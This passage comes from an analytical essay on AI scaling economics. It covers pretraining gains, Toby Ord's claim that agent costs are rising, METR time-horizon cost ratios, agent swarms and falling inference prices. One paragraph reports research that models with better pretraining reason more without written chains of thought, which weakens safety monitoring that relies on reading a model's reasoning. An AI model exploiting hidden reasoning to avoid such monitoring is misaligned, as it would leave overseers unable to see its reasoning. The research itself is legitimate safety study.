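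The Claude figures also give some support to Ord's use of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, as the base model for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 in Kaplan's chart, while their AECI scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. The equal loss makes it unlikely that a much better pretrained model produced the gains Ord attributed to RL and longer answers, though it doesn't prove that the three models share one pretraining run.

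GPT-4.5, the product of a huge pretraining run without reasoning training, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. A developer looking at the table in early 2025 would have seen that reasoning training gave more than twice that improvement at a small fraction of the training cost.

Kaplan expects that if companies agreed to cap pretraining loss, they would use smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more RL. He therefore thinks developers can at least partly substitute RL for pretraining. This matters for Ord's argument because developers should also be able to replace some RL with pretraining when RL becomes expensive.

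### Why the capability scores didn't bend

Even if OpenAI's pretraining sped up sevenfold, its models' abilities did not visibly improve faster. OpenAI gained 22 AECI points in the 11 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), while its loss did not change. It gained another 27 points in the 19 months to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4 in November 2026, while the loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761. The pace slowed from about 24 points a year to about 17.

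In a research note on 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich found no trend break at the corresponding time in either the Epoch index or METR's own capability index, Techkoll reports. As an explanation, they suggest that models differ both in how well the pretrained model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses extra output tokens. Models can write as much as they need on both indexes, so a model can score higher by using its tokens better even if its loss hardly changes. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

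METR hypothesizes that the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved mostly by learning to use long answers, while those of 2026 improved more through pretraining. This shift would explain why overall progress continued at a similar speed. METR made this suggestion in a note, and its notes get less review than its full reports.

If the hypothesis is right, Ord's forecast about RL looks better than the capability trend alone would suggest. If total gains held steady while gains from pretraining sped up a lot, gains from other sources must have slowed, as expected once RL is no longer growing from a low base. But that inference assumes that a given drop in loss always adds about the same amount of ability, and the GPT-4.5 results suggest otherwise. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added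 about 50 points from pretraining alone, but the total gain was 27. Either later drops in loss add less, or GPT-4.5 had other advantages over GPT-4o. McFadyen and colleagues' results don't fit a simple slowdown either, since newer models up to March 2026 were still getting better at using large token budgets.

Ivanov roughly estimated how much pretraining contributes to gains in open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose pretrained versions have the same loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). So about half the progress came from sources that pretraining loss doesn't capture, and about half accompanied better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, pretraining was an important source of gains during the period when many people thought it had stalled.

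### Backlog, data or AI researchers

The speed-up at OpenAI could fade quickly or continue, depending on its cause. gw argues that public information explains most of it without any help from AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's break falls around the same date. gw also says it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once it solved the problem, the company could combine its accumulated research with the chips it had bought in the meantime and train several larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart, which is enough time for runs that outsiders think take three to four months each.

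OpenAI's statements fit this account. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of research in pretraining, RL and alignment. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, a review by the software company Vellum, reports that Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs. This account also makes Anthropic's steadier curve easier to explain, because a company that kept improving its pretraining would not have built up a backlog. If gw is right, the rate of 0.156 a year is temporary and is a poor guide to the rate after OpenAI has caught up.

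Better data is a slower and possibly more lasting source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much better data had contributed since 2019. For each year, they took a publicly known training recipe, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2, and a public collection of text. They then trained small models, mixing recipes and collections from different years. Because the models were trained on different text, comparing their losses on a fixed text would have been unfair, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead.

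A model trained on 2025 data needed 12 times less compute to reach the same score as one trained on 2019 data. Using a 2025 recipe instead of a 2019 one reduced the compute needed by 3.7 times. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by about 44 times over six years, a little less than halving it each year. Much of the data improvement came from selection. In 2019 the usual collection was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

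Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the 10^26 in the frontier laws, and they suspect that the result changes with scale. Bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on more text of lower quality. Besides saving compute, the recipes kept training stable on larger models and more chips, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. Patel and Han also raise the problem behind the fears of 2024, that the internet isn't growing fast enough to keep supplying new text. They did not test whether synthetic text can replace it.

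Pretraining recipes still seem to have room for improvement. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the startup matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, for around $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every public open-weight base model on tests of text prediction. By the scaling laws Magic used for comparison, a model that good would otherwise cost more than $100 million. These results cover only text prediction, and Magic compared itself with open-weight developers, who may be well behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

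The remaining explanation is that AI did part of the research. Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by training small models on different mixtures and keeping the best. Vellum reports that earlier OpenAI models supervised the training of GPT-6 Astra. But the timing makes AI research less plausible as the main cause of the break, because a model that appeared in early 2026 rested on research from 2024 and 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. Pachocki places the big AI contribution in the future, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. METR credited AI with most of the current speed-up at Anthropic, but noted that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

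The explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's rate, OpenAI would reach that range from its internal model's 0.732 in about two and a half months. If the fall in loss slows well before then, a backlog is the more likely explanation. If the fall continues for a year or more, better data or AI-assisted research would have to account for much of it.

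### Shorter answers from costlier models

Better pretraining also seems to reduce the need for long answers, which matters for Ord's argument about costs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this relationship and finds that models built on pretrained versions with lower loss can do more work without written reasoning. This worries draganover for safety reasons, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning see less of it, but it also means that buyers pay for fewer tokens.

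Ord thought developers had run out of this kind of gain, which they pay for in training rather than with every answer. On Ord's charts, better pretraining should shift the inference curve to the left, meaning fewer tokens for the same score.

Larger models cost more per token, though. Willison (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same price as Claude Fable 5. If a smaller model cost $10 per million output tokens, GPT-6 Astra would be cheaper only on tasks it solved with less than a fifth as many output tokens, ignoring the cost of input.

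Some models also do the extra steps internally. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes each token through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next one. Such a model can do more reasoning without writing more tokens, but each pass still uses compute. A falling token count therefore overstates the saving if each token takes more computation, so it is more useful to compare the total compute used to finish a task.

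## Are AI agents becoming more expensive relative to human workers?

Buyers care about the total compute an agent uses because they pay for it, and they can compare its price with a person's wages for the same task. In December 2025, Ord complained in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that almost nobody was making this comparison. METR's charts showed that agents could do longer and longer tasks, but not how much it cost to have agents do them.

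Ord had reason to suspect that the cost of AI agents was rising fast. Over the seven years METR's chart covered, the number of weights in models grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they wrote per task grew about 100,000-fold. Better algorithms offset some of that growth. If cost still grows faster than task length, the record time horizons increasingly show what is possible rather than what is practical, as Formula 1 racing does.

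### Ord's hourly rates

Ord first asked METR what its tests cost, but METR's total spending was a poor guide. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) had introduced the time horizon to express AI ability in human terms, and METR wanted to know the best each model could do at any price. It therefore let every agent run at least until its results stopped improving, and sometimes many times longer than necessary.

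A chart in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 offered a way around this. It plots time horizon against the money spent per task, for several agents and for people, with both axes logarithmic. Ord analysed it in four steps:

1. Draw lines of constant hourly cost. These lines have a slope of 1, because at a fixed rate twice the money buys twice the hours. Cheaper rates lie further to the left.
2. Find the line that just touches each agent's curve. The point where they touch, which Ord calls the sweet spot, is where the agent's hourly cost is lowest.
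3. Find the point where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. Beyond this "saturation point", a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. Ord acknowledges that a tenth is a somewhat arbitrary choice.
4. Check whether the agents with longer horizons also have higher hourly costs.

The hours are the time a person would need, however long the agent takes. An agent that costs $13 an hour therefore does a 45-minute task for about $10. Ord describes the sweet spot as the place where diminishing returns set in. Strictly, the return on each extra dollar starts to fall a little earlier, and the sweet spot is where the average cost per hour is lowest, but this doesn't affect his figures:

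| Worker | Hourly cost at a cheap point | Hourly cost near the full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | roughly $120 |

The agents' horizons differed by a factor of about 15, while their lowest hourly costs differed by a factor of 100. Tasks near the limit of each agent's horizon were particularly expensive. GPT-5's cost rose from about $10 for a 45-minute task to $240 for a two-hour task, about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On these figures, o3 cost about $525 on a task that an engineer would do for $180, and it failed half the time.

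Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend was partly due to an unsustainable increase in inference compute. He expected practical use of agents to fall further behind the record horizons.

Ord acknowledged that the data were limited. The chart covers only a handful of models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a correlation. Some curves jump at the end because the model gave its answer only when the budget was about to run out, so it may have been making progress while its curve looked flat. METR also priced o3 and GPT-5 using the costs of o1, an unusually expensive model, so Ord warned against relying heavily on the finding that they cost as much as people. Another METR chart counts tokens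 instead of dollars and includes more models. The correlation holds there too, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller, which suggests that o1's costs were too high for o3 and GPT-5.

### When higher spending uses up the margin

Ord's hourly cost already corrects for task length, so his claim was that agents were becoming more expensive per unit of human work. Greenblatt's February 2026 post for Redwood Research uses "inference scaling" only for this kind of spending, which reduces agents' cost advantage over people.

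Greenblatt illustrates the idea with a Pareto frontier, a curve that shows the longest horizon an agent can reach at each budget. For people it is a straight line, because an eight-hour task costs eight times as much as a one-hour task. He expects an agent's frontier to start as a parallel line further to the left and then flatten. A better model's frontier stays straight up to longer tasks. If we divide each budget by what a person would cost for the same task, the straight part becomes vertical, and the better model reaches longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost. Developers can repeat such gains without making agents less cost-competitive with people.

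Agents lose their cost advantage over people on the flat part of the curve. For tasks with easily checked answers, Redwood Research gives the example of an agent that needs eight times as much compute to double its horizon. The cost of human labor only doubles, so the cost ratio rises fourfold. If the agent starts at 3% of human cost, three doublings raise that to 12%, 48% and then 192%. The agent would cost as much as a person after about two and a half doublings, or roughly eight months of progress if the horizon normally doubles about every three months.

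Greenblatt's charts use invented data. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with some exceptions. For example, some of the advances behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably came from spending much more on inference compute relative to the cost of human labor.

Ord replied in the discussion of the same Redwood Research post. He agreed that some inference scaling is a problem and some is fine, but he wasn't sure that Greenblatt had found the right way to distinguish them. On METR's charts, an agent's time horizon at first grows more than proportionally with spending. Ord estimated by eye that some horizons grow as the fifth power of compute, so doubling the spending would make the task 32 times as long. Other observations supported his own view. The curves for OpenAI's reasoning models cross, so a model with more RL is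 not cheaper at every horizon. Even where a newer model beats an older one at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point can still be at a higher hourly cost.

Greenblatt replied that METR's curves are not Pareto frontiers. METR ran each agent once with a large budget, then calculated how it would have scored if stopped earlier. An agent with a large budget may leave essential work until late, as GPT-5 did, so it looks worse at a small budget than it would if it had planned for one. Ord accepted this point. It also weakens his hourly rates, because he took them from these curves, and makes the rate near the full horizon less informative for agents that tend to use the whole budget.

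### What successful runs cost

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether inference costs were doubling faster than time horizons. A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data, which built on Greenblatt's ideas, did a version of this test with the costs of individual runs instead of points on a curve.

The cost ratio for each run is the number of tokens times the model's price on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, divided by the human cost that METR records for the task. For each model, the comparison includes only tasks that it solved and that were near the limit of its abilities, with lengths between 0.79 and 1.29 times its 50% time horizon. The recent leading models solved these tasks for about 3% of what a person would have cost. The ratio showed no upward trend across successive models, even as their time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

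Cost ratios at the horizon could hide a group of expensive long tasks that drives progress, so the reanalysis also compared short and long successes by the same model. The longer successes had lower cost ratios, but this is probably a selection effect, since models fail at most long tasks and may succeed mainly on the cheap ones.

The last test estimated how fast the horizon would have grown if companies had capped spending at a fixed fraction of the human cost. The reanalysis fitted two curves for each model, one for the probability of solving a task of a given length and one for the probability that a solution stays under the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product of the two is at least 50%. For example, a model with an 80% chance of solving a two-hour task and a 70% chance that its solution stays under the cap has a 56% chance of an affordable success, so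 its affordable horizon is longer than two hours.

The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the agent's spending was uncapped or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost. For a two-hour task at $120 an hour, the tightest cap is $7.50. At an 80% success rate, the horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

These doubling times measure how fast the horizon grows under a cost cap, not how long the tasks are. A cap of 1/32 is about 3% of human cost, close to the typical cost of a success, so it would rule out about half of a typical leading model's successes near its horizon. The horizon under the cap is therefore shorter than the full one, and some models dropped out of the tightest test. But if a cap halves the horizon and both horizons double about every three months, buyers who apply the cap stay only about three months behind, whereas Ord forecasts a lag that keeps growing.

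### Why GPT-5 looked so expensive

The two methods give very different costs for GPT-5. In the reanalysis, GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, around 1% of an engineer's wages. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range, even with its own prices instead of o1's.

The difference comes from how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve for the success rate across the whole collection of tasks and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A success on an eight-hour task lifts the curve, so it can raise a horizon of two hours, though the model spent nothing extra on two-hour tasks. As the spending cap rises, the successes that lift GPT-5's horizon come from longer and longer tasks:

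| Cap on spending per task | Successes that do most to raise the horizon |
|---|---|
| Under $1 | Tasks of up to 16 minutes |
| Over $10 | Tasks of 4 to 16 hours |

Successes on long tasks that cost more than $10 raise GPT-5's horizon from about 2 hours towards its plateau of about 3.5 hours. (METR's first estimate was a little over two hours, but it has since updated its tasks.) Ord's method divides a budget large enough for those long tasks by a much shorter horizon, in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours and treating the result as the price of an hour's work.

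Across the models in the reanalysis, Ord's method gives rates of $5 to $59 an hour, which are 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the successful tasks near each model's horizon. Because the size of this error varies between models, one model can look seven times as expensive as another that does the same work for the same price. A difference that large is enough to create a trend among a handful of models.

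Ord's figure is still useful as a rough estimate of the most a buyer must be willing to spend on each task to get the model's full horizon, including its successes on very long tasks. Most runs finish well under that limit, and a buyer who only has two-hour tasks can set a lower one. The cost of actual runs is a better measure of whether agents are cheaper than people. Ord commented on drafts of the reanalysis, though that doesn't mean he agrees with it.

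### How far to trust the 3%

The most obvious weakness of the reanalysis is that it is based on successful runs. At a model's 50% horizon, half of the attempts fail, and the model may be solving the half that needs the least work. A company can't assign only those tasks, because it doesn't know in advance which ones they are. When the reanalysis included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but barely changed for most other models. At the 80% horizon, where models solve most tasks and the successes are less skewed toward cheap ones, the AI cost stayed below human cost and the ratio showed no upward trend. Counting only successes therefore probably makes the 3% figure too low, but is unlikely to hide a steep rise.

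The prices are estimates too. METR's data give only the total number of tokens in each run, so the reanalysis assumed that half were input and half were output. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so an agent that mostly reads files would cost less than the estimate. The assumption gave reasonable results on the few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost. OpenRouter's prices can also differ from the developer's own, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were twice as high. Overstating an old model's price makes the early ratios too high, which could hide a modest increase since then.

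METR also ran the models in different agent software, the programs that pass a model's commands to a computer and return the results. Some of these programs use many more tokens than others for the same job. The reanalysis could not correct for this because it found no data in which the software stayed the same across models. It argued that differences in software would have to change costs manyfold to produce a noticeable trend. That is true, but a two- or threefold change could hide a trend of about the same size.

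Agents may look cheaper than they are if they memorized solutions to some of the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, pose some risk of contamination, and that about a third have solutions in the models' training data. A model that remembers a solution needs few tokens to write it down. The reanalysis responded that memorization affects the trend only if it lowers costs more at some horizons than at others. That could happen if newer models remember more of the answers, which is plausible because they train on later and larger collections of text. Transformer also criticizes how METR collected the human completion times, which are used to calculate the denominator of every cost ratio.

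These errors matter much more for the trend than for the level. If METR overstated human times by a factor of two and the token prices were too low by another factor of two, agents would cost 12% as much as humans instead of 3%, which is still a large saving. But the data are too noisy to rule out a slow increase in relative cost. The reanalysis does rule out the strong version of Ord's claim, that the leading agents of early 2026 could do horizon tasks only at close to the cost of his software engineer.

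### Paying for failures and for checking

Finished work can cost more than the tokens used to produce it, because someone has to check whether the agent succeeded. Suppose each attempt costs 3% of what a person would be paid to do the task, and independent attempts succeed half the time. If a free automatic test recognizes success, the buyer needs two attempts on average and pays 6%. If a person has to check each attempt, and checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, each attempt costs 13% and a success costs 26%. Most of that is the checker's wage, so growth in inference compute makes little difference to the total until compute use is several times larger.

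Passing a test is not always enough, either. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject about half of the changes by recent agents that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. People's changes also fail review quite often, so not all of this is a disadvantage relative to human workers, but the rejections add to the cost of using agents. If only a quarter of the attempts in the example above produced acceptable work, each success would cost 52% of the human price.

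The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it works, so a better model can be cheaper per success even when it uses more compute. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports results from SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks that tests how well AI can operate a partly automated laboratory. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of the tasks at $40.61 per task, and Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5% at $46.31. That is about $90 per success for Fable 5.1 and $152 for Opus 5. These results don't include what a laboratory technician would charge.

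It can be worth paying for repeated attempts to get higher reliability. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and failures are easy to recognize, seven attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. At 3% of the human price each, they would cost at most 21% of it. In practice, attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so later attempts are less likely to succeed than the first. Buyers for whom mistakes have serious consequences will still value an improvement from 95% to 100% much more than one from 40% to 45%, and they can't work out what that improvement would cost from a price calculated at a 50% success rate.

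### METR's curves for agents and people

Each agent and each person has a curve showing the score they reach for any amount spent, and much of the argument between Ord and his critics is about where on these curves to compare them. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 note for METR, *Metrics of Agent Ability*, sets out the options. The curves give a cost ratio at any fixed score (Cunningham uses its inverse, so 3% becomes a factor of 33).

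An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the score. Suppose a person's score on some open-ended project rises by one point for every $100, while the agent's score is the square root of its spending in dollars, divided by five:

| Score | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $100 | 25% |
| 2 | $100 | $200 | 50% |
| 4 | $400 | $400 | 100% |
| 6 | $900 | $600 | 150% |

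The agent costs a quarter as much as a human worker for a modest result but 50% more for an excellent one, so a study's conclusion about whether AI saves money could depend on the quality of the results it measured.

METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person's score overtakes the agent's, in this case $400. It defines the expenditure saving as the most a buyer can save by using the agent. Here that is $100, because the agent reaches a score of 2 for $100 and a person would cost $200. Beyond a score of 2, the next dollar improves the score more if it is spent on the person, so it makes sense to switch.

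If the agent's score doubles at every budget, its expenditure horizon rises fourfold, to $1,600. The horizon is very sensitive to small changes when the agent and human curves have similar slopes, and it doesn't exist if the agent is better than humans at every budget. In that case METR recommends expressing the agent's performance as a multiple of human cost.

The first results came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls them underwhelming but adds that the newest models could change that. Inference prices alone can be misleading for this kind of research, because experiments cost the same whoever designs them. If a person earns $500 and runs $1,000 of experiments, an agent that uses $15 of tokens to run the same experiments reduces the total cost from $1,500 to $1,015. The agent's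 cost ratio is 3% if one counts only its tokens but 68% for the whole project.

### Returns to more tokens

These curves raise the question, which Ord took up in autumn 2026, of whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the time. If it did, the cost ratio would not rise with the size of the task, and Greenblatt's straight line would continue indefinitely. For most tasks so far, METR thinks AI does not gain as much. Its researchers describe a tortoise-and-hare pattern, in which agents do better at low spending and people do better at high spending.

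Repeated attempts are the simplest way to use more tokens, but they can be very inefficient. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, an early programming system that solved almost no problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Roughly doubling the success rate thus took a thousand times as many attempts. An agent that costs 3% of a person's wage can multiply its spending only about 33 times before it costs as much as the person, which is roughly half of that thousandfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

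The same arithmetic supports a more optimistic conclusion when returns are better than AlphaCode's. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* argues that many tests stop agents long before they have spent what a person would cost, and that scores would be much higher if agents could continue until their results levelled off or they reached the human price. A single attempt typically levels off as it gets longer, but several shorter attempts can keep improving the result. If so, benchmarks understate what agents can do at competitive prices, and companies could still improve results by spending more on inference. This unused capacity is real, but it is the one-time margin in Greenblatt's argument, so a company can use it only once.

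How long the reserve lasts will depend on whether newer models get more out of each token. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that benefit from extra compute only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving well beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. This ability is fairly recent, and Tillman expects it to improve as developers find better ways to manage long contexts and coordinate agents. If it does, models could take on tasks far longer than any they trained on. Buyers would still pay for the tokens, so the effect on the cost of agents relative to human workers depends on whether the length of tasks that models can complete grows in proportion to the spending.

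The curves are difficult to measure for the reason Greenblatt gave. METR warns that stopping one long run at different points is not the same as making separate runs with different budgets, because an agent that knows it has a day will plan differently from one that knows it has a week. People also plan differently depending on how much time they have. Ideally, both agents and people should know their budget and how the result will be scored before they start, but nobody yet knows how much difference that makes.

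### Returns to more agents

Companies can also spend more tokens by giving a task to many agents at once. Ord calls these swarms a new form of inference scaling. His essay *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark summarizes, finds that ten agents achieve about as much as one agent with three to five times the tokens. Economists see similar diminishing returns when more researchers work on a problem, and they measure them with an exponent λ, called the "stepping on toes" parameter. A swarm of N agents does as well as one agent with N^λ times as many tokens, so a threefold to fivefold gain from ten agents means λ is about 0.5 to 0.7.

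A swarm therefore costs more for the same result, but finishes sooner. In Ord's example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, so each used half as many, and in theory the swarm took half the time. With a λ of 0.5, the square root of four is two, so the example fits the low end of the range. Extending the threefold to fivefold figure to larger swarms gives the following:

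| Agents | Total tokens for the same result | Time for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 3.3 times as many | 1/3 to 1/5 |
| 100 | 4 to 11 times as many | 1/9 to 1/25 |
| 1,000 | 8 to 37 times as many | 1/27 to 1/125 |

If one agent costs 3% of a person's wage, 1,000 agents would cost 24% to 111% of that wage to produce the same result. This is the clearest case in which extra compute uses up agents' cost advantage over people, because the cost rises while the task stays the same. The calculation assumes that λ stays constant as the swarm grows a hundredfold, but it could rise or fall.

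A company in a hurry would compare the swarm with a team of people, though, because one person working at a normal pace would be too slow. Clark notes that swarms behave much like such teams. If both lose about the same share of their effort to coordination, the cost of 100 agents relative to 100 people is about the same as the cost of one agent relative to one person. A company can also run out of people with the right skills to hire, whereas it can start more agents whenever it has the chips.

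Buyers already pay for this kind of scaling. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that the multi-agent version of Claude Research uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. If an agent cost 3% as much as a human worker, a 3.75-fold increase in its cost would raise that to about 11%. Unlike in Ord's comparison, the extra tokens are meant to make the answer better as well as faster.

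Swarms may look better on runs larger than those in Ord's data. A model can only attend to a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent that exceeds this limit has to replace its earlier work with a summary, and Ord guesses that its returns then get somewhat worse. Epoch AI similarly says that multiple agents can productively use more tokens than current models can handle in one context. But agents in a swarm also read only summaries of each other's work, so their advantage is uncertain. Ord thinks some of the resulting loss already shows up in his data on shorter runs.

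Better coordination could reduce the waste. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes an experiment by Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, in which an older and a newer swarm each built a version of the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer swarm reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This was a single project, and Cursor has an interest in the result, but it suggests that early swarms were wasteful partly because they were poorly organized. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ because AI research by large swarms could then speed up AI progress less. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that adding agents will increase AI's abilities dramatically. Both are concerned with what swarms can achieve regardless of cost, but for most buyers a swarm makes sense only when the time it saves is worth more than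 the extra tokens cost.

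## How fast does the cost of a given capability fall?

Buyers who can wait may save more than any better-organized swarm could save them, because the price of work that AI can already do keeps falling. Epoch AI made this its main objection to Ord in its February 2026 reply. Epoch agreed that long answers cost a lot when a capability is new. But all the models behind Ord's hourly rates were state of the art when they came out, and the same work gets much cheaper afterwards.

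In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score on a low reasoning setting with about 5 million. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold in a year, the low end of Epoch AI's very rough general estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

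METR (2026) calls this kind of measure expenditure at a fixed score. It is finite only if the agent can reach that score, so a cost series starts when some model first succeeds, at whatever price, and can't help predict when that first success will come.

### Other estimates of the yearly fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, made the most careful estimate. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then fitted a line relating the logarithm of cost to score and date. The date term gives the yearly fall for an unchanged score:

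| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

These results support Epoch AI's range for maths and science. The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall. This is unfortunate because companies use agents most for software.

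Other sources report much faster falls. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits a trend to the cheapest model at each score on WeirdML, which gives a 64-fold fall per year, and finds a similar rate on another set of coding exercises. In its longer-run example, the cost of matching GPT-4's score fell more slowly, from $0.60 per task in June 2023 to $0.0014 about two years later, or roughly 20-fold a year. *State of AI*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports a 128-fold fall during 2025 for models as capable as o1. That figure is a price per token, though, and a newer model may write more tokens for the same answer. Gundlach and colleagues counted the extra tokens, which is one reason their rates are lower.

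### What happened to the price of o3's puzzles

Ord had made a forecast that newer data can test. When a preview of o3 did well on ARC-AGI at a cost about 1,000 times a person's, he estimated that the gap would take five years to close. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, give later costs per task on the same set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. They put o3's cost somewhat higher than Ord did:

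| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per task | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |

The price of beating o3's best score fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 14 months. Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than the $3 Ord assumed for a person, so the thousandfold cost gap closed almost four years early.

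Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the drop in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro to fewer parallel attempts, which is a one-time saving. This is a fair point about o3's top score, since OpenAI paid 175 times as much to raise the score by the last 12 points. But the cheaper o3 run made only six attempts per task, and Gemini 3 Flash beat it by 9 points at about 1/150 of the cost, which fewer attempts can't explain. Training aimed at this kind of puzzle might explain it, but Vahdati and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of such training from better reasoning.

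The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% for $1.93 per task. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task. Gemini 3 Flash soon came within 4 points of that for $0.23. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% in July 2026 at a negligible cost per task.

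### Why the price falls

The cost of an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the cost of each token, and developers have reduced both.

A model with fewer weights does less computation for each token, and distillation is one way to make a small model good enough. A strong model writes out solutions to many problems. The developer discards the solutions that fail a check and trains a smaller model to predict the rest token by token. The smaller model learns the steps as well as the final answers, without having to discover them by trial and error.

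Most of the FrontierMath saving came from shorter reasoning. Better pretraining and training for brevity can both cut the number of tokens a model needs. More reasoning can also lower the cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test made of unfamiliar games. With ARC Prize's standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for about $50,000 with reasoning switched off, and 62.7% for $26,000 at the maximum setting. It probably made better moves at the maximum setting and so wasted fewer.

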